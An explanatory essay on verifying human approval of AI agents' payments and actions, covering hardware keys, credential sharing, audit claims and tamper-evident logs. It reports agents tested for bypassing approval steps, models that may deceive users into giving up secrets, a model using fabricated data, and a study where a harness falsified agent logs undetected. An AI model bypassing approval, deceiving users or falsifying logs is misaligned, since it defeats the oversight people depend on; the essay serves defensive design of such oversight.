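People might delegate approval because they are lazy, or because they want to do something harmful and blame the agent later. Breckenridge and colleagues also cite evidence that language models can deceive and steer people, so an agent might talk its user into giving up a secret.

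The difference between the two guarantees matters most in a dispute. Suppose $40,000 of deposits disappear, and the bank produces a valid signature from the bookkeeper's device. Under a weak guarantee, the bookkeeper can reply that the agent had a copy of the key and must have signed. The bank can't disprove this, so the signature is not evidence of who approved. Under a strong guarantee, that reply fails because software could not have produced the signature by itself.

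This could also help a regulator check compliance with laws that require human oversight, such as the EU's AI Act. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest using strong guarantees for this purpose, though they note that the proof would not show that the person paid attention. It also would not show which person approved, so the bookkeeper could still claim that the owner had the phone that day.

### Two keys on one hardware wallet

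The bank needs to know that the approver's device holds the signing key and that nobody else has a copy. Attestation can establish the first, but it establishes the second only if it also shows that the user can't extract the key. This hardly matters if the approver is honest, because they won't copy the key for the agent.

A Ledger hardware wallet can use either kind of key. Most Ledger apps sign with keys derived from a recovery seed, a secret that the user keeps so they can recreate the keys if the wallet breaks. An app could accurately attest that such a key came from a genuine Ledger. But the bookkeeper could enter the seed into software that the agent controls, which would give the agent the same key and let it sign transfers without the wallet.

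The wallet can also sign with an endorsement key, which the firmware derives from a secret the manufacturer put in the secure chip. This key never leaves the chip, and the recovery seed can't recreate it. If the bank accepts only signatures from this key, the bookkeeper can't copy the key needed to sign.

The screen, buttons and chip are the same in both cases, but the seed-derived key gives a weak guarantee and the endorsement key a strong one. In the terms of Theorem 7, if an approver with an extractable key delegates, the channel between the device and the bank changes from authentic to insecure, so condition (ii) fails. The bank therefore has to use the attestation to check the particular key, rather than judge the device by its model.

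The bookkeeper can't keep a backup of such a key, because anything that restored it elsewhere could also be used to give it away.

An approver who wants to delegate may also be able to add a key instead of copying one. Breckenridge and colleagues found that an existing authenticator on a World ID account can authorise a new one. An approver could add an authenticator that the agent runs, and the new authenticator's proofs would pass the same check unless the service required evidence that they came from World's genuine app.

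The Talisman token and the Countersign phone app, which both passed the comparison of devices for honest approvers, also give a strong guarantee. However, the bank still can't tell whether an iPhone has been jailbroken, which is a bigger risk here because approvers themselves may want to get around the phone's restrictions.

### A machine that presses the button

Even if nobody can copy a key, a machine can use it to sign by pressing the right button. Breckenridge and colleagues concede that a determined person could set up sensors and motors to do this for an agent, but consider that a significant barrier. They add that such a person could not plausibly deny knowing about the machine. That helps only if somebody finds the machine, because its signatures look the same as a person's.

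Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attacks, met this problem in 2021 when it proposed security keys as a replacement for CAPTCHAs. Meunier, in *Humanity wastes about 500 years per day on CAPTCHAs*, describes how the test works:

1. A visitor to a website clicks a button to say that they are human.
2. The browser asks for a security key, and the visitor plugs one in and touches it.
3. The key sends an attestation. At least 100,000 keys from the same batch are supposed to share its identifier, so Cloudflare learns who made the key but can't single it out.
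4. Cloudflare checks the manufacturer's certificate and lets the visitor in.

This takes about five seconds, compared with an average of 32 for a CAPTCHA.

Meunier also raises the objection that a drinking bird, a toy that repeatedly dips its beak into a glass, could press the touch sensor. Meunier replies that the bird can't work faster than the key produces attestations, and that this rate is slower than that of professional CAPTCHA-solving services. Cloudflare would also keep its other defences against bots.

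This is a reasonable answer for Cloudflare, which mainly has to stop attackers from flooding websites with requests, but it doesn't help the bank. An agent that makes 60 payments a day needs only 60 touches, and one touch is enough to approve the theft of the deposits.

In a later paper, *Let The Right One In*, Whalen, Meunier and colleagues (2022) take the weakness more seriously and aim for a test that nothing can pass without a human. They concede that an automated device can get around touch keys but consider biometric sensors resilient to this. Cloudflare had already extended the experiment to devices that recognise a face or fingerprint.

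The published reactions to the test were mostly about convenience. Wolberger (2022) tried it for a W3C discussion of CAPTCHAs and accessibility and found it worked smoothly on an iPhone with Face ID. He considered this a big improvement on the first versions, which had seemed to require a separate security key. In a public trial of 1,896 sessions by Whalen and colleagues, only about half of the attempts succeeded. A bank that adopted such a test would need another way to serve people whose device or browser failed, and that alternative might make it easier to hand approval to someone else.

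A motor can reproduce a touch much more easily than a face or fingerprint. But a willing approver can make a mould of their own finger more easily than a thief could, and moulds have fooled some fingerprint readers.

### Shared logins among medical staff

If a colleague can press the button, an approver can hand over approval without using a machine. Hospitals offer some evidence of how often people let others act under their name, because each staff member is supposed to have a personal login for patients' records.

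Hassidim, Korach and colleagues, in *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records* (2017), surveyed Hebrew-speaking medical staff online in 2014. They emailed the survey to people they worked with and posted it in Facebook groups for medical staff. They asked respondents whether anyone had ever given them a login, because asking whether they had shared their own might have discouraged them from answering.

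Of the 299 people who answered, 220 (73.6%) had received at least one colleague's login. All 45 residents (doctors in specialist training) had received one, compared with 38 of the 66 nurses. The 171 people who gave a number had received 4.75 logins on average.

The true proportion could be much lower. Only around 12% of the roughly 2,500 people who saw the survey responded, and those who had noticed the problem may have been more likely to take part. If none of the people who didn't respond had ever received someone else's login, the share would be about 9%. The survey counted people who had ever received a login, so it doesn't show how many staff gave theirs away or how many entries in patients' records carry the wrong name.

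Much of the sharing seems to have been a way to get necessary work done. Among interns, 83% said they had needed the system for their work but had no account, compared with 33% of the other respondents. 69% of interns also said their own permissions were too narrow, compared with 24% of the others. A bank would create the same pressure if it required the bookkeeper's approval while the bookkeeper was on holiday and had no deputy.

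*Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* shows why it is hard to get reliable figures on login sharing by asking people. Most of the hospital staff interviewed denied sharing logins, but five members of the support team said it happened. One physician said a busy colleague might answer a call about a patient's medicine with "Just fix it, I'm busy". An overworked approver might say much the same to an assistant or an AI agent.

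### Idena participants who did not control their accounts

The hospital staff mostly shared logins to get work done. Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019, shows what can happen when people are paid to hand over control. It aimed to give every human one account, one vote and an equal reward. To keep an account, a participant had to solve six picture puzzles within two minutes, every one to three weeks. Everyone took the test at the same time, so one person could rarely pose as two or three.

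*Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) reports that bots did not manage to create fake accounts during the study period, August 2019 to May 2022. Real people solved the puzzles, but many did not control their accounts afterwards. Organisers paid people to solve the puzzles and held the private keys to their accounts. Some organisers used modified software that hid the keys from the participants. One admitted finding more than 500 people willing to take part.

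To measure the practice, Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools (groups of accounts under one manager) that had ever had more than 100 accounts. All of them showed signs that someone other than the participants held the keys, such as many accounts making the same kind of transaction at once and sending their earnings to one wallet. Some pools had financial ties to each other, so the researchers counted 23 separate organisers. By May 2022, these organisers controlled at least about 40% of the accounts in the network, which had peaked at 15,778 accounts the month before.

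These transactions are good evidence that other people had the keys, but they don't show what the participants had agreed to. Some may have knowingly paid a manager to run their account. Ohlhaver and colleagues think this is unlikely on such a scale because they found no advertisements for such a service, no legal disputes and no customer complaints. Two large organisers, with about 14% of all accounts between them, also confirmed that they paid people to take the test. The study left out 84 pools of 15 to 100 accounts, so the true share could be higher. Nikulin founded Idena, and both Nikulin and Berman held its tokens.

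The 40% figure is a poor forecast for banks. Rewards of 2 to 14 dollars per round attracted people who wanted the money and had little to lose, while a bookkeeper who lends out an approval could lose their job. But Idena shows that regularly proving a human is present doesn't keep that human in control of the account.

If nobody could have extracted the keys, the organisers' work would have been harder, because they would have needed each participant, or the participant's device, for every transaction. But the participants were already turning up every few weeks for a few dollars, so some would probably have tapped a phone to approve transactions as well.

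### What fingerprints, penalties and branch visits can stop

Each of the usual remedies works against some kinds of transfer and not others:

| Measure | The agent has a copy of the key | A machine presses the button | Another person uses the device | The approver obeys the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A key that nobody can extract | Stops it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| The same key with a fingerprint or face check at every approval | Stops it | Makes it much harder | Stops it if the device recognises only the approver | No effect |
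| Penalties for handing over approval | May deter it | May deter it | May deter it | Little effect |
| Approval in person, with an identity check | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it unless the impostor fools the staff | Little effect |

How well a fingerprint or face check prevents lending depends on where the comparison takes place. A phone normally reports only that a finger matched one of the fingerprints stored on it, so if the bookkeeper also stores the owner's fingerprint, the owner can approve every transfer. An app can make the phone disable the key when someone adds a fingerprint, but this doesn't help if the owner's was there from the start.

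The bank could instead compare a live picture of the approver's face with one it took at enrolment. This would catch the owner, but the bank would have to store biometric data and guard against deepfakes.

Hassidim and colleagues doubt that stronger checks would have solved the problem in hospitals. They expect that staff would leave physical tokens for one another just as they share passwords, and that biometric checks might drive staff back to paper forms. They suggest letting junior staff take one urgent action with full permissions and automatically notifying a senior colleague. A bank could similarly enrol the bookkeeper's deputy under the deputy's own name and notify the bookkeeper of every transfer the deputy approved. This would remove the most innocent reason for lending a phone.

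Penalties work only if someone is likely to notice the transfer. Let g be what the approver gains by handing over the job, d the chance that the bank finds out, and F the cost to the approver if it does. An approver who cares only about the money will hand over the job whenever

g > d·F.

If handing over approval saves 10 dollars' worth of time and being caught costs 1,000 dollars, the bank has to catch more than one case in a hundred to deter it. In the medical survey, sharing a login was against the rules and could be a crime, yet most respondents had received someone else's login. The survey did not cover how often anyone was caught.

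Idena tried to deter people from selling their accounts by locking up a fifth of each account's earnings. Anyone with the key could withdraw that money, which closed the account. A buyer could not trust a seller who still knew the key, so few people sold accounts outright. But the deterrent did not stop organisers from running pools of people whom they paid repeatedly, because both sides gained from continuing. Idena at first had no penalty for running a pool, so its experience doesn't show whether a penalty would have worked. Ohlhaver and colleagues expect that organisers would respond to penalties by hiding their transactions better.

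Approval in person covers the most cases. At a branch, staff can compare the bookkeeper's face with a passport and read out the transfer, and neither an agent nor a motor can take the bookkeeper's place. The owner could still have told the bookkeeper what to say. Staff could ask in private whether anyone had applied pressure, but a bookkeeper who speaks up could still lose the job. Visits also take too long for anything but rare decisions.

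### A field test of who actually approves

None of these studies measured how often someone other than the enrolled person approves an agent's actions. Breckenridge and colleagues tested whether agents would bypass an approval step, not whether people would let someone else approve for them. The medical survey and the Idena study concern different incentives, and most of their participants used passwords or keys that anyone could copy.

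A bank could measure it by randomly assigning several thousand business customers to one of three methods:

1. The approver uses a key that they can copy to other devices.
2. The approver touches a device whose key nobody can extract.
3. The approver uses the same kind of key with a fingerprint or face check every time.

For a random sample of approvals over six months, the bank would video-call the approver within a few minutes. It would use contact details it had collected itself, compare the person's face with the one from enrolment, and ask what they had just approved and for how much. Customers would have to agree to the calls in advance but would not know which approvals the bank would check. The bank would also have to promise not to punish anyone for what it found during the test, or people would have a strong reason to avoid the calls.

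If each approver gets at most one call, about 435 checks per group would give the bank an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 10% to 5% in the share of approvals that someone else made. The groups would have to be larger if the true rates were lower. An approver who has lent out the phone may be less likely to answer, so the bank could report one rate that leaves out unanswered calls and another that counts them all as transfers.

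The bank should also record how many approvals arrive late and how often customers switch to a fallback method. If the third group handed over fewer approvals but moved half of its payments to paper forms, the fingerprint check would have been much less effective than the bank would conclude from the calls alone.

The calls would miss a bookkeeper who sits next to the owner and taps when told to, and could miss one whom the owner briefs quickly enough. To find out how often approvers simply obey, the bank would need some owners to ask their own staff to approve a transfer that plainly broke the rules. The bank would block the payment and count how many people refused.

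## Can an outsider check the approval when the operator keeps the records?

A bank can run tests like these because it keeps its own records and can call its customers, but a tenant can do neither. If $40,000 of deposits disappears, the tenant has to rely on someone else's record of who approved the transfer, and the property company may have written most of it.

The five views differ on who needs convincing. Under the first view, a signature from a trusted device mainly convinces the bank at the moment of payment. Supporters of the second view also want a name in the record, so that an auditor can question that person later. Under the third view, the bank could show the tenants that two people took part without naming them. Supporters of the fourth view want outsiders to see contracts and payments as well as logs. The fifth view requires the least evidence about approvals, since a bank statement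 is enough to show whether deposits went only to tenants.

Each party sees a different part of what happened:

| Party | What it sees | What it cannot see by itself |
|---|---|---|
| The payment agent | The messages and files that reach it | Who was behind a message reporting an approval |
| The bank | The transfer, the signature it checked and the account's history | Who operates the agent, and what the owner told the approver |
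| An auditor | Whatever the company and the bank hand over afterwards | Anything that nobody recorded or handed over |
| A tenant | The lease and the missing deposit | Whether there was an approval step at all |

### What the agent can check

The agent is the first party that could refuse to act on a doubtful approval. Suppose the property company runs two agents, one that talks to staff and one that prepares payments. The first tells the second that the bookkeeper has approved the transfer. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, contains several rules relevant to such a message.

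Claude is supposed to take instructions from its principals, which are Anthropic, the operator and the user. Anything else it reads, such as a document or a search result, is a "conversational input", and Claude should treat instructions in it as information. Anthropic also counts what a subagent (an agent directed by another agent) returns to the agent directing it as a conversational input. If a subagent reports that the bookkeeper agreed, the directing agent should therefore weigh the report as evidence of consent rather than treat it as the bookkeeper's own consent.

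An agent that directs subagents counts as their operator or user, so they give its messages more trust than it gives theirs. If it tells a payment subagent that "the bookkeeper has approved this", the message comes from a principal. But the report of the approval is still second-hand, and the subagent may have no way to check it.

Anthropic's guidance also covers text in the user's part of the conversation that claims to come from the operator. Unless that claim is verified, Claude should be wary of giving the text more than a user's level of trust, though it can be less wary if the text asks for more caution. By the same reasoning, an agent could obey an unverified order to stop a payment more readily than an unverified order to make one.

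OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) uses a "chain of command" to settle conflicts between instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every instruction has an authority level and can come from OpenAI, developers or users. A relayed approval is hard to place in any such ranking because the agent has to work out whose message it is before deciding how much authority to give it.

Both documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged in October 2025 that its production models did not yet fully match its specification. Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026) describes a test in which researchers divided Anthropic's document into 205 rules. Newer models were much less likely to break these rules than older ones, but Claude still occasionally used fabricated data.

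A careful agent could catch some false approvals, but it can't inspect the bookkeeper's phone or find out who is holding it. Its refusals don't help the tenants much if the owner's log is the only record of those refusals.

### Turning a promise into a claim that someone can check

Companies often describe an approval step in one sentence, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argue that nobody can check a sentence like this until it specifies four things:

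- the policy that the actions must meet, and which version of it;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
- the rule for reaching a verdict, fixed before anyone reads the records.

The list is adapted from accounting. Before accountants agree to examine a company's statement, professional standards require them to ask whether they have suitable criteria and can get the evidence they need.

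An audit of the claim can then end in three ways. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that at least one action broke the policy. It is *supported* if they establish that no action in the period went unrecorded and that every action complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them to outsiders. Under the firm's Policy P-7, each external email with an attachment must be covered by a grant, a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and contain a hash of the attachment, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out.

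The claim becomes "every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met P-7, version 3". This is narrower than the firm's original promise. It leaves out emails without attachments, and it lets one approval cover a batch of documents for the same recipient. Both exceptions might surprise a customer who had read only the original promise.

Three systems supply the records. The agent logs its own actions, the authorization server logs the grants, and a mail gateway logs deliveries. Every external email has to pass through the gateway.

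### Three emails and three results

All three records agree for the email labelled tx-19. The authorization server logged a user's approval of the grant at 10:02:11 on 4 March. The agent sent the email three seconds later, and the gateway logged its delivery a second after that. The recipient and the attachment's hash are the same in each record, so the email met the policy.

Email tx-23 went to a press address two days later. The agent's log contains a confirmation from the agent's own chat window, under the same user's account, but no reference to a grant. The gateway shows that the email went out with the attachment. If the server's log is complete for the period and holds no grant for this email, the email broke the policy. A single violation contradicts the claim for the whole of March, even if every other email was in order. This finding concerns only the missing grant, so the user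 may still have wanted to send the email.

The agent's log also lists no grant for tx-31, but here the server's log for that hour was lost when the firm moved its storage. A grant may have existed, so the result for this email is undecidable, and Zhao and colleagues would count it as an error to report a policy violation. They would report the lost log as a separate failure.

One bad email, such as tx-23, is enough to contradict the March claim. Even without tx-23, the claim would still lack support until someone had matched every delivery in the gateway's log to a grant.

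The example is a teaching case, and Zhao and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real audits. They suggest testing it by planting known violations in complete records, deleting some of the evidence, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

### Why the operator's own log can never support the claim

Zhao and colleagues prove that an auditor who reads only the operator's records can't properly conclude that every action complied. They do this by comparing two possible histories that leave the same records.

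Let R(w) be the records that the auditor reads in world w. A decision rule is sound if it gives "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. Now take two worlds with

R(w₁) = R(w₂),

where the claim is true in w₁ and false in w₂. The rule reads the same records in both, so it has to give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in w₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong in w₁, which leaves only "undecidable".

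When the operator writes all the records, an auditor can't confirm from those records alone that a person approved every email. Suppose a person approved every email in the log for a month, but the agent also sent one that nobody approved and the operator left it out. The auditor would read exactly the same log as if that email had never been sent. A more detailed log wouldn't help, because the operator could leave the email out of that too.

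The argument also applies to a single approval. If only the operator's software recorded that a person agreed, the software could have written the same entry without asking anyone.

Zhao and colleagues assume in their proof that when an independent system logs an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it. That assumption failed in the tenants' case, because the property company's owner opened an account in the bookkeeper's name. Without the assumption, the two-worlds argument also applies to tx-19, because a colleague using that user's account would have left the same three records.

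In the example, "independent" also means that other teams at the same firm run the authorization server and the mail gateway. That may be enough for a manager checking on the team behind the agent, but a client who suspects the firm itself would be looking at three records the firm controls.

### An unaltered log can still be incomplete

Companies often answer doubts about their logs by making them tamper-evident. In a hash chain, each entry includes a hash of the one before. If eᵢ is the i-th entry, the log stores

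hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

Changing the fifth entry changes h₅ and every hash after it. An outsider who already holds a copy of the latest hash will notice. If no outsider has one, the operator can rewrite the whole chain and present the new version as the original.

A valid chain shows only that nobody changed the entries after they were recorded, so an operator can leave out a transfer and still produce a valid chain. At the invented firm, the agent's log passes every check and lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the account. The result for that email is undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

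Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on real software. The program that runs an agent and passes messages between the model and its tools, called the harness, usually writes the log. In all 16 agent frameworks they examined, only the harness wrote the log. They added a hash chain to one harness and then made it falsify its log in 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the model in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

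Logs also lose content by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejects a model's reply if it contains several tool calls, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar rejection left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one model, though the logs looked complete.

Even careful readers often missed changes to the logs. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 logs and asked readers whether anyone had changed them. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals, while a panel of people flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals. An auditor who asks a language model to review the property company's logs should also be careful with the reasons it gives. The models overestimated the share of their evidence that came from anything other than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points.

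A second record worked much better. The researchers placed one separate logging program between the harness and the model, and another where the harness acts on the computer. They then compared this outside record with the harness's own log. Anything only in the outside record had been omitted from the log, and anything only in the log had been invented or changed. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

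The test used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and none involved a human approver. It also assumed that whoever ran the outside record was honest. If the property company's owner ran both programs, the tenants would again be relying on the owner.

Records can also be incomplete in less obvious ways. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an organisation that hashed public web pages with a tool that stopped reading at 8,388,608 bytes. For 74 addresses, the tool returned exactly that many bytes, so the hash may have covered only the beginning of the page. Each hash was correct for the bytes the tool read, and no signature would have revealed the problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to state whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what it left out. A bank's report on approvals could state that it covers every transfer above 10,000 dollars from one account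 and excludes standing orders.

### Receipts, witnessed logs and the bank's own records

Schrock designed authorization receipts partly because auditors otherwise have to trust logs written by the party they are auditing. Anyone who has a receipt, the approver's public key and a published checkpoint of the log can check the receipt without contacting the company that issued it.

The checkpoint uses a Merkle tree. The log's software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, called the root, remains. It signs and publishes the root. The receipt includes the hashes needed to get from its entry to the root, about 20 for a log with a million entries. If a checker combines them with the entry's hash and gets the published root, the entry was in the log when the checkpoint was made.

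A tenant's lawyer could run this check on a laptop years later, even if the company that ran the approval software had closed. The check shows that an enrolled key signed this transfer, but not whose key it was or whether someone has since revoked it. It also doesn't show whether the other transfers had receipts.

Outside witnesses make it harder to rewrite a log. If several organisations keep copies of each root, an operator who replaces an old entry will produce a root that doesn't match theirs. Ghanem and Al-Bander rank evidence by the strongest attacker it can withstand. An agent's own account can't withstand any attacker, and a log controlled by the agent's provider can withstand tampering by the agent but not by the provider. A log with outside witnesses can withstand tampering after an entry is added. Only records made inside specially protected hardware rank higher, because they can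 also withstand someone who invents an entry before it reaches the log.

In the property company's case, the log would record the owner's false approval with a valid signature and the correct time, and the witnesses would then preserve that record unaltered.

The bank's records are the most useful, because money cannot leave the account without the bank. Its list of outgoing payments is therefore close to complete, which no log on the company's side can guarantee. If the bank also refuses to pay until it has verified an approval, and stores that approval with the payment, an auditor can match each payment to its approval. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a design for legal controls on agents, includes a similar step that lets the other organisation in a transaction verify an approval itself. This step is most clearly needed for approvals given in a workplace chat program such as Slack, which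 the other organisation would normally not see.

The bank is outside the property company but not neutral. If it released deposits without a proper approval, it may owe the tenants money, so it has a reason to present its checks favorably. If an outside witness held the root hashes of the bank's log, the bank at least couldn't alter the record after a complaint to make itself look better.

The company that provides the language model may hold another useful copy, which the owner can't edit. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored versions of 708 model calls, and all of them matched their outside record exactly. Such copies could show what the owner told the agent to do, but they might not show the approval, since a person's click goes to the harness and may never reach the model.

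### What no log can show about the approver

None of these records would reveal a private arrangement between the approver and the owner, as the two-worlds argument shows. In one world, an outside accountant reads the transfer and approves it freely. In the other, the owner has promised the accountant cash, and the accountant approves the same transfer from the same phone at the same moment. The receipt, the witnessed log and the bank's files are identical in both worlds, so an auditor who reads only those has to report that they cannot tell whether the accountant was independent.

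Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that their grades assume the parties don't collude outside the relationships on the map. The grades therefore don't account for a secret payment.

A log can't show whether the approver understood the transfer either, though it can preserve more of what they were shown. Schrock lets the agent add its reason for asking, such as an unusually large amount, and the approver signs that reason along with the action.

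### Confidentiality and cost

The obvious objection to giving outsiders more evidence is privacy. A full record of the property company's approvals would include tenants' names and bank details, the bookkeeper's working hours and possibly a scan of the bookkeeper's passport. An email agent's log may contain confidential documents.

Hashes solve part of this. In the email example, the log stores a hash of each attachment, so an auditor who already has the document can confirm that it is the right one, while other readers learn nothing about its contents. A plain hash protects short data poorly, because a reader could hash every possible account number and look for a match. Schrock therefore permits *salted* hashes, which mix in a random value before hashing. The bank could give each tenant the random value for their own repayment, so they could check its payee without seeing anyone else's.

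Zhao and colleagues would also limit the second record to the fields that the decision rule needs, and restrict who can access it and how long it is stored. This can make unexpected problems harder to investigate, because nobody knows in advance which field a dispute will depend on. For deposits, the amount, payee, approver, time and evidence of approval would cover most disputes. The bank could keep the passport scan and disclose it only to a court.

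Cost is less of an obstacle than it may seem. The second record that Dai and colleagues built needed about 230 lines of code beyond the rules for each log format. As stored, it took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs it checked, though the minimum was 1.08 times. Staff time probably costs more than storage, because someone has to run the second system and investigate every mismatch.

A two-person company is unlikely to do this and has little need to, because its bank already keeps an independent list of payments. The bank would do the extra work and could spread it across many customers. For actions that no outsider records, such as deleting a file on the company's own server, someone would have to create the second record. That may be worthwhile at a water plant but not for most office work.

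### Records that would settle a dispute over the deposits

The bank's promise to the tenants could take this form: "Before every transfer above 10,000 dollars from the deposit account in March, a person who does not operate the agent approved the exact amount and payee." An auditor would need different records for different parts of it:

| Disputed point | Record that bears on it | Who should write it |
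|---|---|---|
| Which transfers took place | The complete list of payments from the account | The bank |
| Whether someone approved this exact transfer first | The signed approval, with the text shown and the time of the bank's check | The approver's device and the bank |
| Whether a human used the device | Attestation for the key, and the result of any biometric check | The device's maker and the bank |
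| Whose device it was | The enrolment file, including any later change of phone | The bank, after meeting the approver |
| Who operated the agent | Sign-ins and changes to the agent's instructions | The firm that hosts the agent |
| Whether the approver could refuse | Employment contract, payments and past refusals | Several parties, and never completely |

For the 40,000-dollar transfer, the first three rows would raise no suspicion because the owner used a genuine phone and approved the exact payment, so the dispute would depend on the fourth. If the bank enrolled the bookkeeper from an emailed form, its file is consistent with both a real bookkeeper and an impostor, and the claim can't be settled. If the bank had met the bookkeeper and registered the phone in person, the owner would have needed that phone or a replacement, and the file would show any replacement.

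Zhao and colleagues leave open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the needed evidence. This matters because an owner who has stolen the deposits would prefer a finding of "undecidable" to "contradicted", and could get one by discarding a log. The bank and the property company could specify in the account's terms that if the company fails to produce a record it agreed to keep, the bank will treat the transfer as unapproved and the company must repay the deposits.
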